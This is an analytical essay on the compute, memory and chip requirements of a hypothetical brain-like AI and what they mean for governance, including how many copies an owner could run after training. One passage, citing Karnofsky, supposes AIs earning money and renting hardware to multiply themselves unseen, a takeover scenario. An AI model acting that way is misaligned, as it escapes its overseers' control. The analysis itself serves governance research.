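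The harder condition is that an AI needing 10^14 FLOP/s must perform about a hundred operations on each byte it fetches to fit on the card. Byrnes has one good example of how a chip could manage this. The primary visual cortex consists of many small patches, each handling a bit of the field of view, and he thinks each patch has to learn separately how to detect edges. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. The visual cortex is only 18 percent of the neocortex, though, and Byrnes says he has no "comparably tidy story" for most of the rest. He guesses that, in general, the brain needs a thousand synapses for a piece of information used in a thousand calculations, because synapses both store information and calculate with it. If so, a chip could store the information once and reuse it. If most synapses instead hold different information, Cannell's estimate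 of a hundred chips is better than Byrnes's estimate of one.

### Copies that learn can't share their parameters

Companies that run language models reduce the memory problem by batching, which means serving many users with each reading of the parameters. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters of one byte each. An RTX 4090 has to read all 10 gigabytes to produce one word fragment, which takes a hundredth of a second, while the arithmetic takes only about a four-thousandth. Since every user has the same model, the card can do the arithmetic for about 40 users during one reading, producing 40 times as much text with little extra memory traffic.

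Each user still needs some private memory for the conversation so far, which can limit the number of users. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight A100 chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, using prompts of 128,000 word fragments. The language model Qwen3-4B, whose parameters take up about 8 gigabytes, could serve only 24 requests at once, so each request may have used as much as 26 gigabytes. Their own model, designed to need less memory for long texts, served 76.

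Each copy of a brain-like AI that keeps learning would also have its own parameters. The copies would start out identical, but their parameters would differ after one had spent a month on chemistry and another on tax law. A chip that had read one copy's parameters from memory could not then use them to run the other. This is an inference from how chips run today's models, since nobody has a brain-like AI to measure.

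The table shows what this would mean for the three cases from the previous section, and for a fourth in which Byrnes's unproven factor of 100 cuts the arithmetic to 10^12 FLOP/s. It assumes many copies and ignores other private memory.

| Case | Cards per copy, identical copies | Cards per copy, separately learning copies |
|---|---|---|
| Low, with 100 times less arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |
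| Middle | 10 | 10 |
| High | about 1,000 | 4,200 |

Continual learning adds nothing to the cost in the low and middle cases, because each copy already needs all the arithmetic its cards can do. In the high case, memory is the limit, and copies that learn separately cannot share it, which makes each one about four times as expensive. The difference is greatest if the AI is very efficient. One card could then run twenty identical copies, but twenty copies that learned separately would need ten cards, because only two sets of parameters fit on each card. A private buyer could still afford ten cards, so the extra cost would slow the growth of a large workforce more than it would hinder a small group.

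An owner could reduce the computing resources needed by stopping copies that do routine work from learning, or by storing only each copy's differences from a shared set of parameters. If the learning method allowed it, the owner could also merge the copies' learning every night. The right-hand column is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

### What simulations of brain tissue have achieved

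Neuroscientists already run sparse, brain-like networks on ordinary chips, usually to study the brain rather than to build AI. Their standard test is the 2014 square-millimetre model described above. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected results for many kinds of hardware, and Schöfmann and colleagues have since set a new speed record with chips from the British company Graphcore. In the table, a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

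| Hardware | Year | Speed relative to real time | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary server nodes | 2018 | 0.4 | 9,941 |
| SpiNNaker 1, a neuromorphic machine | 2019 | 1 | 601 |
| One RTX 4090 | 2023 | 3.7 | 74 |
| 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20 | 48 |
| Four Graphcore chips | 2026 | 22.7 | 13 |

The energy figures are only roughly comparable, because some cover whole machines and others only the chips.

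The RTX 4090 runs the simulation 3.7 times faster than real time, but the network is tiny. It produces about 960 million synaptic events per second of simulated time, so the card handles some 3.5 billion per second of real time. In that second the card could in theory perform 83 trillion operations, or about 24,000 for every event. Overhead wastes part of this capacity. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the software has to start four small programs on the chip at each step. Senk and colleagues calculate that the delay in starting them would by itself limit the simulation to about ten times real-time speed.

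Byrnes estimates that the whole brain has 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events per second. At the measured rate, that would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 gaming cards, not counting the time they would spend exchanging spikes.

That exchange seriously slows larger models. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated the vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. On 32 data-centre graphics chips, the model ran about 15 times slower than real time. A model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, is slower still. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that simulating ten seconds of activity takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine. That is about a quarter of an hour if every core is busy, or some 90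 times slower than real time.

Golosio and colleagues ran a random network with 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 A100 chips. They projected that JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. The Jülich team has since shown that a network of that size can run on the machine, according to Futurism's *Computer Brain*.

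In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, with 100 trillion synapses. They used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built from general-purpose processors. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the nodes' theoretical peak. Delivering spikes took little arithmetic but a lot of irregular memory access. Messages between processes averaged only 357 bytes, and Feng and colleagues estimate that messages of this size would use about 4 percent of a network link's capacity. They don't report how fast the simulated brain ran compared with a real one, so we can't use their FLOP/s figure to test Carlsmith's estimates.

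Because the synapses in this simulation never learn, the program doesn't have to store them. It recreates them from a random-number formula each time a neuron fires, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a test on a small part of the brain. It couldn't do this for synapses that had changed with experience. Senk and colleagues warn that any of these models needs more computing resources when learning is added, and that even the best simulation software can't yet handle learning in the larger models.

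### Simulating neurons is different from running the brain's algorithm

These results would refute Byrnes if a brain-like AI had to reproduce every neuron and synapse, but he expects programmers to leave out details that neuroscientists deliberately keep. Two recent simulations suggest how much computing power such detail can require. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, helped to simulate a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Dueweke (2025) reports that the model had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Feng and colleagues report that it used 145,728 nodes, about eight times as many as their own simulation of a human brain, which had thousands of times more neurons. The simulations ran on different machines, but their models also differ: the mouse neurons have a detailed internal structure, while the human ones are simple points that add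 up their inputs and fire.

Even a simple model can contain unnecessary detail. Senk and colleagues describe how researchers replaced the individual synapse strengths in the square-millimetre model with one average value for each group of neurons, without changing the network's overall firing statistics. A set of equations for average activity could reproduce the main statistics without simulating any spikes.

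This only partly supports Byrnes. The square-millimetre model has random connections and performs no task, so averaging its synapses destroys no knowledge. In a brain that has learned chemistry, that knowledge may be stored in the differences between synapses. Nobody has shown how much of such a brain can be averaged without losing what it has learned, and the simulations can't show this until they include learning and do something useful.

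### Chips built to work like the brain

If sparse signalling turns out to be essential, neuromorphic chips might run the AI much better than graphics chips. They store information next to the circuits that use it and compute mainly when a signal arrives, which avoids much of the fetching of data from memory. The 2024 review *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* gives the example of Neurogrid, a partly analogue system that Stanford University built in 2013. Neurogrid used 0.12 nanojoules per synaptic event, compared with 210 for a graphics chip running the same simulation. Real synapses use less than a thousandth of a nanojoule.

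So far, these systems are small compared with a brain. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, contains 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 chips. Intel gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and its maximum power as 2,600 watts. Holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such machines, which would together draw up to about 2 megawatts.

Fast memory beside the processor takes up a lot of space on a chip, which limits other designs too. Schöfmann and colleagues needed four Graphcore chips just to hold the 300 million synapses of their test network. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would take more than a million chips. Increasing the number of chips to eight slowed the small network from 22.7 times real time to 15.6. Graphcore's chips and IBM's NorthPole are made for ordinary machine learning, but they have the same advantage of keeping memory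 close to the arithmetic.

Neuromorphic chips also tend to restrict which networks they can run. The original Loihi limited the precision of the synapses and the behaviour of the neurons. BrainScaleS-2, an analogue chip, has room for about 131,000 synapses, so the square-millimetre model would need over 2,000 of these chips. But analogue circuits can be fast when a network fits on them. An earlier BrainScaleS system can run a smaller version of the model 10,000 times faster than real time. SpiNNaker 1 at first ran the full model 20 times slower than real time, and reached real time only after programmers changed how they divided the work.

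Its successor, SpiNNaker 2, should be about ten times more energy-efficient and fit about ten times as much on a chip, according to Senk and colleagues. The Dresden company Sparxity, until recently called SpiNNcloud, has installed a SpiNNaker 2 system with 656,640 cores at Jülich. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that the company is now expanding from neuromorphic computing into running AI models. None of this shows that a brain-like AI would need such a machine. A researcher looking for the brain's learning method might still find one useful, because it runs sparse networks without forcing them into full tables.

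### Language models with spikes

Some developers have adapted brain-like signals to ordinary chips. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, developed on graphics chips from the Chinese company MetaX. The models can turn their internal signals into sequences of spikes, with about 69 percent of positions empty. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar approach that replaces the usual multiplications with additions triggered by spikes.

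Pan and colleagues made SpikingBrain2.0, a model with 5 billion parameters, by converting Qwen3-4B. Making the model and a version that handles images took under 7,000 hours of A100 time in total. SpikingBrain2.0 averaged 66 percent across eight general tests, compared with 70 percent for the base version of Qwen3-4B. The gap was much wider on the 2024 questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 77 percent and the best version of SpikingBrain2.0 scored 47 percent.

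The conversion worked on graphics chips because Pan and colleagues left out what those chips do badly. They explain that conventional spiking neurons suit large-scale training poorly, so they simplified the neurons' behaviour until the model could train with ordinary matrix multiplication. Their speed gains on Nvidia hardware came from low-precision arithmetic and a way of handling long texts that needs less computation. The spikes offer savings only on special chips, and the team has so far tested that in a computer simulation of a circuit. The simulated circuit used 47 percent less power and 71 percent less chip area than a conventional design.

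SpikingBrain2.0 learned from an existing language model by standard methods, so it isn't a test of brain-like learning. It does show that AI developers tend to change their ideas to suit the graphics chips they have. Someone trying to discover the brain's learning method would probably do the same, and would be more likely to notice a version that ran well on those chips.

### What the answer would mean for control

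If a brain-like AI can learn on a gaming card, as the cheap-training hypothesis supposes, it can also run on one, because for an AI that learns continually, training and running are the same kind of work. Running it could require special chips only if training did too, and in that case tens of thousands of people couldn't train such an AI until that many could buy the chips.

If ordinary graphics chips are good enough, many people already own the hardware. Byrnes mentioned in January 2023 that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold within months of the card's release, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs. In the low case, each card could run a copy of a human-level AI, which is why he thinks only something as extreme as totalitarian surveillance could control the technology.

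If brain-like learning needs special chips, governments could also control it by regulating the companies that make them. These companies are few and sell mainly to laboratories, so a government could require them to report their customers or get a licence for large sales. This would be much easier than tracking gaming cards, and export limits could extend the controls to other countries.

That control might not last. The RTX 4090 is made with a 5-nanometre process, which only a few factories can run. SpiNNaker 2 uses an older 22-nanometre process, and Pan and colleagues designed their test circuit for 28 nanometres, which many more factories can handle. The 35 boards in the table use reprogrammable chips that anyone can buy for other purposes. Once people knew that a design could run a human-level AI, chip companies in several countries would have a strong incentive to produce it. A government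 would have to set up its controls before then, while neuromorphic chips were still a research product with little commercial value.

Ordinary chips might also run brain-like learning, but inefficiently. If Cannell is right, one copy would need about a hundred high-end chips, and a thousand copies would need a hundred thousand. Monitoring large installations would then have some value, even though the chips were common. But a better neuromorphic chip could remove most of that protection by letting each copy run on a few chips, so regulators would need to watch the makers of special hardware as well as the owners of large data centres.

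## How many copies the training hardware can run afterwards

After training an AI, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) calls the number of copies they can run a key parameter for governing AI, because it affects how strongly a new model can change the world on the day it is ready. For a large language model, the number can be close to a million or well above it. For a brain-like AI that took little computing power to train, it would probably be between a few dozen and a few hundred.

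### The formula

Running one copy for a second takes a certain amount of computing. Suppose that learning from one second of experience takes *k* times as much. An AI that learns from twenty years of experience then needs as much training compute as one copy would use in *k* × 20 years of work. If the hardware gets through all of that in one calendar year, it could instead run *k* × 20 copies side by side for a year. In general:

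copies = *k* × (years of experience ÷ calendar years of training)

The formula doesn't include the size of the AI or the speed of the chips. A larger AI needs more hardware per copy, but its owner also needed more hardware to train it in the same amount of time. The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running an AI as at training it, and that they have enough memory for all the copies.

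For today's language models, *k* is about 3. A model in use only has to process text. Training also requires working out how to adjust the model's parameters, which takes about twice as much computing as processing the text. A brain learns while it works, so its *k* is about 1. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work.

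### A language model: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about one of its models to fill in the formula. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and produce. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips.

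A fast human reader reads roughly 450 English words per minute, or about ten tokens per second. Reading 14.8 trillion tokens at that speed without a break would take about 47,000 years. Dividing by 57 days, or 0.155 years, gives about 300,000, and multiplying by 3 gives about 900,000 copies. Assuming five tokens per second instead would give 1.8 million copies, each half as fast, so the total amount of work would be the same.

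Published figures support the value of *k*. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter used, or 74 billion FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, which is 3.4 times as much. Most of the excess over 3 comes from relating each token to earlier ones, which the count of two FLOP per parameter leaves out. The paper's figure also implies that the main training phase took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. So a rule on training compute may already fail to cover hardware that can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a language model.

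Measurements of the model in use give a lower number of copies. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a machine with eight H100s could write 22,300 tokens per second in answer to prompts of 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek's cluster had the equivalent of 256 such machines, which could run about 570,000 copies at that rate. The true number would be lower, because the test used separate machines to read the prompts.

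Longer tasks reduce the number much further, because each copy has to keep data in memory for every token of text it is working on. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, which Zhao and colleagues present as a large improvement on other models. Its 2,048 chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Split among 900,000 copies, this memory would hold at most 2,600 tokens per copy, or about four pages. If every copy used the longest text the model can handle, 128,000 tokens, the memory would hold only about 18,000 copies, and fewer after making room for the parameters.

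Memory bandwidth is also a limit, and Zhao and colleagues explain that it often slows a model's writing more than arithmetic does. Results from a weaker chip, the H20, fit that explanation. It has only 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic speed, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), but a machine with eight H20s wrote 5,700 tokens per second. That is a quarter of the H100 machine's rate, with prompts twice as long. The two teams set up their software differently, so the comparison is rough.

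The figure of 900,000 is therefore an upper bound, and it counts streams of text at human reading speed, not human-level workers. Ord points out that if a task takes a hundred times as much computing because the model thinks for longer, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

### "Millions" and "several hundred million"

Two widely quoted forecasts assume that the first human-level AI will leave its owner with a similar surplus of hardware. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats his 2024 definition of "powerful AI": an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and can be run as "millions of instances" on the resources used to train it. He doesn't derive this number, but says it matches the size of the computing clusters he expected by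 about 2027. He also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, as an illustration rather than an estimate.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check of Amodei's "millions". Zhao and colleagues note that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. By the formula, 100,000 H800s could do the arithmetic for 44 million copies of DeepSeek-V3 at ten tokens per second each, or for 4.4 million copies of a model that needs ten times as much computing per token. That supports Amodei's figure, but if each copy of the larger model ran at 100 tokens per second, the same chips could run only 440,000.

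The H800s couldn't reach that speed anyway. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the connections between the chips would limit a copy to 67 tokens per second in theory. The theoretical limit is about 1,200 for a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips much more closely. A large cluster of recent chips could plausibly run as many copies as Amodei describes, at the speed he describes, as long as the model isn't too big.

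Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a far higher number in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calculated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He assumed that the AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work by one copy. The training hardware could run all of those copies at once only if training had taken about a year, which would have required some 32 million H100s at full speed.

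Karnofsky took his assumptions from a report in which Ajeya Cotra forecast AI progress from estimates of the brain's computing. For his example, he assumed that human-level AI would arrive fairly early, around 2036. Cotra's central estimates were later and, he said, would have given even more copies. His training figure now looks high for language models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put most of the company's 2026 Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. At the rate of computing Karnofsky assumed for each copy, 10^26 FLOP would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. But a copy may also need much less computing than he assumed. DeepSeek-V3 needs less than 10^12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens per second, and at that rate 10^26 FLOP would run more than 3 million copies for a year.

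### A brain-like AI

Under Karnofsky's assumptions, training takes several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year. Byrnes puts the ratio at 20 for a person. He has no good explanation for the gap and mostly says that "different algorithms are different". If a brain-like AI learns as efficiently as a person, its owner will have far less hardware after training. With 20 years of experience and *k* = 1, training in three months takes enough hardware to run 80 copies, and training in two weeks takes enough to run about 520.

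The table shows how many gaming cards this means in the low, middle and high cases for the size of one copy.

| Training time | Copies afterwards | Cards, low case | Cards, middle case | Cards, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4,200 |
| 3 months | 80 | 80 | 800 | 80,000 |
| 2 weeks | 520 | 520 | 5,200 | 520,000 |

The first row suggests that anyone with a gaming PC could train such an AI, but only slowly. A card that can only just run one copy at human speed needs 20 years to give that copy 20 years of experience. Training much faster would take hundreds of cards, even in the low case, and a way to make them learn together. The owner might link the cards to run one very fast AI, or let many copies gather experience in parallel and merge what they learn. Nobody knows whether a brain-like method would allow either.

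Memory can again reduce the number of copies. In the high case, the 80,000 cards that train an AI in three months have about 1,900 terabytes of memory in total. Each copy that learns separately needs 100 terabytes, so the cards could hold only 19 copies. In the other two cases, the cards have enough memory for every copy.

Byrnes expects training to be faster and to need less hardware than the table suggests. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that it will take "maybe a couple weeks" and that researchers will use something like ten H100s. He says it might take many months on a single gaming card. He bases these guesses on the assumption that the AI will learn at least 100 times faster than a person, partly because it avoids various human inefficiencies.

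In the low case, ten H100s can do enough arithmetic to run 100 copies, so two weeks would give the AI just under four years of experience. Byrnes's guess holds only if the AI can learn from that little experience or each copy needs less than 10^14 FLOP/s. If the AI learns from less experience, the owner can run about 100 copies on the same chips afterwards. If it still needs 20 years of experience but each copy takes a fifth as much computing, the owner can run about 520, provided the chips have enough memory.

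Cheap training would therefore remove the chokepoint that governments' present rules depend on, but it would also leave the first owner without the hardware to run a very large number of copies immediately. If it takes ten thousand copies to pose a serious danger, an owner with hardware for 520 needs about twenty times as much, and buying or renting it takes time and may leave records. If twenty copies are enough, even the owner who trained for three months can run them on the first day.

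This conclusion is less secure if owners give their AI much more experience than a person gets. Byrnes mentions an argument, which he attributes to Carl Shulman among others, that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years. The argument is based on language-model scaling rules for how much data suits a model of a given size. On this view, people stop at a few decades only because they die. Byrnes is sceptical, partly because he doubts that such rules apply to the cortex, and partly because people's skills tend to level off. But if an owner found that 2,000 years of experience produced a much better scientist than 20 did, packing those 2,000 years into three months would take enough hardware to run 8,000 copies, and all of that hardware would be available afterwards.

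### Owners with more hardware than they trained on

The formula counts only the chips that did the final training, and an owner may have many others. DeepSeek's chip-hours leave out its earlier research and experiments. A group looking for a brain-like method would have to experiment too, and might run twenty versions at the same time to save months. If each version trained in two weeks, the group would then have enough hardware to run about 10,000 copies.

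A large AI company would start with far more copies. With 100,000 H100s, it could run about 800,000 brain-like copies that learn separately in the low case, 80,000 in the middle case and 80 in the high case. The small numbers in the table apply to a university group or a start-up, which Byrnes thinks could well make the discovery. If a company with large data centres made it, or copied it soon afterwards, hardware bought for language models would let it run the large number of copies that the training hardware could not.

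One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that something like this will happen in any case. The reader expects an early, inefficient version of the new method to run on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This version might need 1,000 times the computing of a human lifetime to match top experts. The number of copies the hardware can then run depends on the kind of inefficiency. If the AI needs 20,000 years of experience instead of 20, a three-month training run leaves enough hardware for 80,000 copies. If every second of thinking takes 1,000 times more computing, in both training and use, the hardware can still run only 80 copies.

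Owners can also rent more hardware. Byrnes noted in January 2023 that eight connected A100s cost less than $10 an hour. At that price, the computing for one copy would cost up to about 40 cents an hour in the low case and $4 in the middle case. Karnofsky argues that AIs doing skilled work could earn money and rent more hardware, usually without anyone having to appear in person. At 40 cents an hour, a copy that earned an ordinary professional wage could pay for dozens of others, until it ran out of paying work or chips to rent.

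In the high case, a copy that needs 100 terabytes would occupy more than 150 of these machines and cost about $1,600 an hour, which is more than most kinds of work pay. Ord expects that language models could also cost more at first than the people they could replace, if they reach human level by thinking for a long time. That would give governments some time to study them.

### Leaks and retraining

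Byrnes doubts that the ratio of training compute to running compute matters much for governance. Even if the ratio were several hundred million, so that only a few closely watched companies could train a human-level AI, he expects that the trained parameters would end up on the dark web "sooner or later". Anyone who downloaded them could then adapt the AI to new purposes, which he considers about as risky as training one from scratch and which takes far less compute.

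He offers no evidence that a leak is inevitable, but developers voluntarily publish the parameters of many strong models, including DeepSeek-V3. Training DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete model can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card. Restricting who can train a model does little to restrict who can run it once its parameters have been leaked or published.

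But someone who downloads the file doesn't get the cluster that produced it. The $10,000 server produces about as much text as two copies writing at human reading speed, whereas DeepSeek's chips could in theory run 900,000 such copies. The ratio may therefore have little effect on who obtains an AI but a large effect on how many copies the first owner can run at once. Ord adds that stolen parameters are worth less when most of the expense is in running the model, because a thief still has to pay to run it. He makes an exception for thieves who need only a few hard answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons.

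With a brain-like AI, a stolen file would mainly help people with little hardware. Stealing it would save only two weeks of training for someone who can run 520 copies, but 20 years for someone with a single card, in the low case. The thief also wouldn't have to do any special training to adapt the AI, because it would keep learning as it worked.

If the method became public, nobody would need to steal anything. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could then train their own AI. Ten thousand of them, each with hardware for 80 copies, could run 800,000 copies in total. That is nearly the theoretical limit for DeepSeek's cluster, but no single owner could direct all of the copies.

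## How far longer thinking can replace more copies

An owner with enough hardware to run a hundred copies could instead run one copy much faster, or let a few copies spend far longer on each problem. A limit on the number of copies makes the world safer only if these other uses of the hardware are much less dangerous.

### Three ways to use the same hardware

Suppose three institutes each pay for a hundred years of scientific work. The first employs one scientist for a hundred years (like an AI, this scientist doesn't age). The second employs a hundred equally able scientists for one year. The third employs one scientist who thinks a hundred times faster, also for one year. The first is like giving an AI more thinking per task, the second is like running more copies, and the third is like running one copy faster.

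| Task | One scientist, 100 years | A hundred scientists, one year | One scientist at 100 times speed, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that takes 30 years of thought, each step building on the last | Yes, in 30 years | No | Yes, in about four months |
| Searching a huge program for errors | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Fifty month-long experiments, each depending on the one before | Yes, in about four years | No, only twelve | No, only twelve |
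| A year's thinking, due in a week | No | Only if the work divides into parts | Yes, in four days |
| Watching a hundred places at once | No | Yes | Mostly, by switching between them |

The fast scientist is the most versatile at desk work. One mind running at a hundred times normal speed can do a hundred jobs in turn, while a hundred people can't divide up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. But speed doesn't make cells grow faster, and only the scientist with a century can wait for fifty experiments in a row. A hundred scientists working independently will probably make different mistakes, while one scientist who starts from a wrong assumption may keep it for the whole hundred years.

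All three take roughly the same total computation. The long-lived scientist needs hardware for only one copy, while the other two need a hundred times as much hardware for a hundredth of the time. A fast copy saves memory because it has only one set of parameters, but it is hard to build because the connections between chips limit its speed.

### Ord's exchange rate

A language model thinks for longer by writing more text before it gives its answer. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord compares pretraining, the first phase of a model's training, to an employee's school and university education, and inference to the time the employee then gets to do a job. An employee who has ten minutes to write a client's report writes down whatever comes to mind, but with a hundred or a thousand minutes they can criticise the draft and rewrite it.

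In his 2025 analysis, Ord uses an Epoch AI estimate that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. Under Epoch's estimate, the increase needed could be anywhere from a thousand to about two million times.

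Longer thinking uses more inference on every task, so the same chips can run fewer copies. With a hundred times more inference per task, the 520 brain-like copies left after a two-week training run would fall to five. With 10,000 times more, DeepSeek's cluster could run 90 copies of its model instead of a theoretical 900,000. In the interview, Ord gives the example of an AI that would have cost $1 an hour to run but costs $10,000 an hour because it relies on inference instead of pretraining. At that price, it might change very little at first.

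Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on published benchmark scores and concluded that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more inference to reach the same score. In his example from a science test, the ratio is smaller, at about 14 times (1.6 million tokens against 111,300). Both figures fit Epoch AI's estimate, but he compared models released at different times, so better training methods may explain part of the difference.

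He also found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. This makes a jump from 10^24 to 10^27 less plausible, since a small model may stop improving long before it uses 10,000 times more inference.

High running costs may protect the public for only a short time. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, Ord's $10,000 an hour would fall to $1 in a little over two years. The estimate is very uncertain, and part of the fall comes from smaller models and better software, which a brain-like AI might not benefit from.

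*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, cites DeepSeek-R1 as proof that a model below the threshold can already match a leading one. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But o1 also thinks at length before answering, so longer thinking alone can't explain how DeepSeek caught up.

### Why the gains level off

The simplest way to use more computing power on a problem is to try it again. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, a hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99 percent. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of finding the answer.

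The owner also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A computer can do this for a proof in a formal language or a program that must pass a test. For example, AlphaCode, an AI that writes programs, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15 percent with a thousand tries and over 30 percent with a million (METR, 2026).

Without an automatic way to check answers, the owner might choose the most common one or use another model to pick the best. METR quotes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts. More attempts make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, but that answer may be wrong.

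Letting a model revise its work also has limits. METR (2026) tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on the agents, METR estimated that the best agents were better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,000. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, came from random variation in the timings.

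METR suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so sending it back to the same problem yields less than the first attempt. In these comparisons, people started more slowly than agents but kept finding improvements for longer. METR expects this difference to disappear eventually as agents improve.

A more capable model can gain more from longer thinking on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times more compute than the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a hard test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on an easier test. Extra thinking therefore helps a weak model least on difficult problems, where its owner would need it most.

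### What the 2026 tests found

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six language models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. The table shows the average results from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

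| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain in percentage points | Success, one long attempt | Success, ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
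| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The ten shorter attempts look better than they would be in practice, because McFadyen and colleagues counted them as a success if any one was right. For medical advice, a doctor would have to find the good answer among the ten. On FrontierMath, where attempts build on earlier work, splitting the budget helped very little, and the three newest models did better with one long attempt. That result comes from only twelve problems.

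Long attempts also helped more when answers could be checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't.

A very large effort on one mathematical problem can be worthwhile, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane, which mathematicians had worked on for nearly 80 years. According to METR, OpenAI also reported how the chance of solving the problem changed with the amount of computing used.

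In long computer security tasks, too, a model can quickly check whether an attack has worked. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Around 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

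AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If the trend continued, reaching 55 percent would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. At the roughly $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI later reported for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, that would cost about $1,100. The budget grows quickly, but it starts so low that an individual could afford to double it several more times.

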